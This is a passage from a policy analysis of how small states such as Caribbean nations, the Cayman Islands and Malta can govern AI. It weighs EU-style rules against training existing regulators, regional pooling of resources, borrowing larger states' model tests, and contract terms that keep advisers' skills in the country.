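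But the task force didn't turn any of those four risks into a recommendation. Outside experts can alert a small government to a risk, but local people still decide whether to act on it. The task force's advice focuses on problems its members could already see, such as AI that understands Caribbean English poorly, fake election videos, and the threat to Jamaica's 60,000 jobs in call centres and other outsourced services. That was a reasonable choice for a group with one year and no budget for testing, although a recommendation on cyberattacks would have been useful.

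An adviser's first list of risks can also cause problems later. Ghana kept its advisers' risk section almost unchanged through a change of government, and a smaller state would have fewer people to rewrite one. If a Caribbean government now adopts a strategy with headings for bias, privacy and jobs, the next version will probably have the same headings. So a list that draws a government's attention to more risks today could lead it to overlook others in ten years' time if nobody has updated it.

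CARICOM also has a regional security agency, and the Caribbean has a disaster management agency. Either could be working on cyberattacks or outbreaks without mentioning AI, and an adviser who spoke only to the technology ministry would miss that work.

### The Cayman argument against EU-style rules

Many governments look to the EU's AI Act as a model. Deasey-Weinstein argues that it suits countries with dedicated regulators and bodies that can assess AI systems, which most small jurisdictions don't have. Even the EU has struggled to apply it. In May 2026 its institutions provisionally agreed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Only eight of the 27 member states had named a single point of contact, although the EU had set aside roughly €1 billion for the law.

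The Cayman Islands have a large financial sector, and residents use the same AI products as people in London. Deasey-Weinstein does not claim that small places face smaller risks, but proposes training existing regulators instead of creating a new one. The financial regulator already assesses risk, and the ombudsman's office already deals with compliance across borders. The territory can also get every relevant decision-maker into one room and test a new approach within months.

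This argument is convincing about institutions but less so about the EU's rules. Malta has to apply the same AI Act with a 44-person authority, MDIA, which says Malta was the first EU country to publish national legislation fully implementing the Act, so size alone doesn't explain the delays elsewhere. But publishing a law is much easier than enforcing it, and Malta has help that the Cayman Islands lack. The EU's AI Office oversees the most advanced models for all 27 members, so MDIA doesn't need its own experts on biological weapons.

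Relying on existing regulators could also narrow the list of risks a government considers, even without a consultant. A financial regulator will notice fraud and an ombudsman will notice breaches of privacy, but neither has an obvious reason to ask whether a hospital could keep running if its AI agents failed. A small government that relies on existing regulators would need to go through the whole list and name someone for each risk, even if one official is responsible for several.

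Deasey-Weinstein also relies on advice from peers, including Malta's national AI coordinator, the Isle of Man's digital agency, AI Singapore and a former chief technology officer of the UK government. Their advice costs little and draws on experience with similar problems. But peers may share the same gaps in knowledge, and no contract obliges them to answer when something goes wrong.

### Alternatives to a consultancy

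The Caribbean AI Task Force favors pooling resources regionally. Most CARICOM states have well under a million people and negotiate alone with large technology companies. The task force recommends common minimum standards, oversight by an existing regional body, and joint risk assessments that no member could afford by itself. It deliberately gives no cost estimates, leaving those to the institutions that would carry out the work.

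Small island states have pooled expertise before. A project to improve storm and flood warnings in the Pacific cost about $4.8 million between 2021 and 2024, or roughly $2 per person in countries with a combined population of about 2.3 million. Small states can therefore share technical services at a modest price, but they may find it harder to agree on AI rules than on the need for storm warnings.

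A regional framework is also a template, so it could leave out a risk that only one government had noticed. The task force avoids part of this problem by rejecting a uniform model for every state. It could go further by asking each government to add at least one local risk to the common list.

UN agencies offer assessments, advice and training, usually as part of a larger programme. They have no AI products to sell, and governments can compare their results with those of other countries. UNESCO's regional roadmap for the Caribbean drew on more than 1,000 people. But a UN agency has to satisfy all its members, and its assessment questions are often general. Singapore runs shorter courses for officials from small states, and more than 25 countries have taken part since 2023, according to IMDA. The courses last one week, so officials can learn whom to contact but don't have time to learn how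 to test a model.

Seconded experts may suit small states better than any other outside advisers, and several Pacific governments already host economists through the ODI Fellowship. But the risk that the expert becomes the only person who can do the job is greatest in an office of three people.

Adopting a larger state's tests would save the most money on severe risks. If the UK finds that a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, the same model can do so in Barbados. Barbados therefore needs to see the result and know what to do with it, but doesn't need to repeat the test. Larger states could help a great deal by sharing summaries of their findings with governments that will never have a testing laboratory.

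Tests for bias and reliability transfer less well between countries. Speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creole languages than on the dialects that dominate their training data, according to the Caribbean AI Task Force. A test written in Singapore or London might not detect this gap. Small states could therefore borrow tests for severe risks and devote their own limited time to local languages and services. IMDA's testing tools are open source, so a Caribbean university could add local examples to them.

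Small states can also choose not to write a separate AI strategy. Amanda Watson, commenting on the Devpolicy article, asked whether Pacific countries needed one or could include AI in their existing digital strategies. The AI Asia Pacific Institute replied that a separate document would be easier to update because AI changes so fast. Malta's experience suggests otherwise, because revising its strategy took more than two years even with a dedicated authority. A few pages in an existing digital plan may be easier to keep current.

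The task force disagrees and blames the lack of strategies for unclear responsibilities, poor purchasing rules and scattered investment. It also argues that a region without a strategy has no coordinated plan for fake videos during elections, but an electoral commission could write such a plan on its own. A strategy is most useful when several ministries need to share money or staff. If a country has only two or three people working on AI, spending six months on a strategy would keep them from working on a privacy law or on backups for the hospital's computers.

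### Contract terms that keep skills in the country

A small state that does hire an adviser can at least write a contract that helps its own staff retain some of the adviser's knowledge. BCG and JICA recommend joint teams and knowledge transfer, but a contract can define "knowledge transfer" so loosely that a single slide presentation would count. The terms below are more specific, though most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI policy.

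| Contract term | Problem it addresses | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least two named officials work with the adviser throughout | The knowledge leaves with one person | Indian textile plants often dropped a new practice after a manager left |
| Officials carry out the task themselves before the final payment | The adviser delivers a report that nobody can update | The Indian consultants taught managers on site for four months, and the plants still used about half of the new practices years later |
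| The government owns the drafts, data and tests, and may share them with its neighbours | Each country pays for the same work again | The UK's institute owned what Faculty developed under one of its orders, so at least one supplier has accepted part of this term |
| Systems use open standards, and the government can move its data | Changing supplier becomes too expensive | Rwanda tried to replace Oracle's systems in 2021 because of their cost |
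| The adviser returns after a year to test what officials can still do | Skills fade without anyone noticing | The follow-up study in India found losses that an earlier visit could have caught |

The best evidence is the Indian trial, which supports teaching people on site but doesn't test the contract terms. An official learning to judge an AI model's safety also has a harder task than a plant manager and gets much less feedback.

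An adviser who has to train two officials and return a year later will charge more than one who only writes a report, and a small state has little bargaining power. A group of states could get better terms by agreeing on a standard contract and refusing to sign anything weaker. The Caribbean AI Task Force already recommends common purchasing standards that would require AI suppliers to make their systems transparent and open to audit. CARICOM could set common standards for buying advice too.

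Before buying training, a government also needs to know who lacks which skills. The task force recommends assessing six groups separately, including ministers, regulators, purchasing officials and technical staff. A minister may only need to know which questions to ask, while a purchasing official has to recognise a bad contract. Without separate assessments, an adviser is likely to offer everyone the same introductory course.

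Even a good contract can't stop a trained official from emigrating. The task force describes the loss of skilled workers as a long-standing problem in the Caribbean but cautions that the most widely cited estimates date from 2006. Governments could reduce the damage by keeping the adviser's training materials and tests at a regional university, where the next official can learn from them. The University of the West Indies already has an AI centre that could do this.
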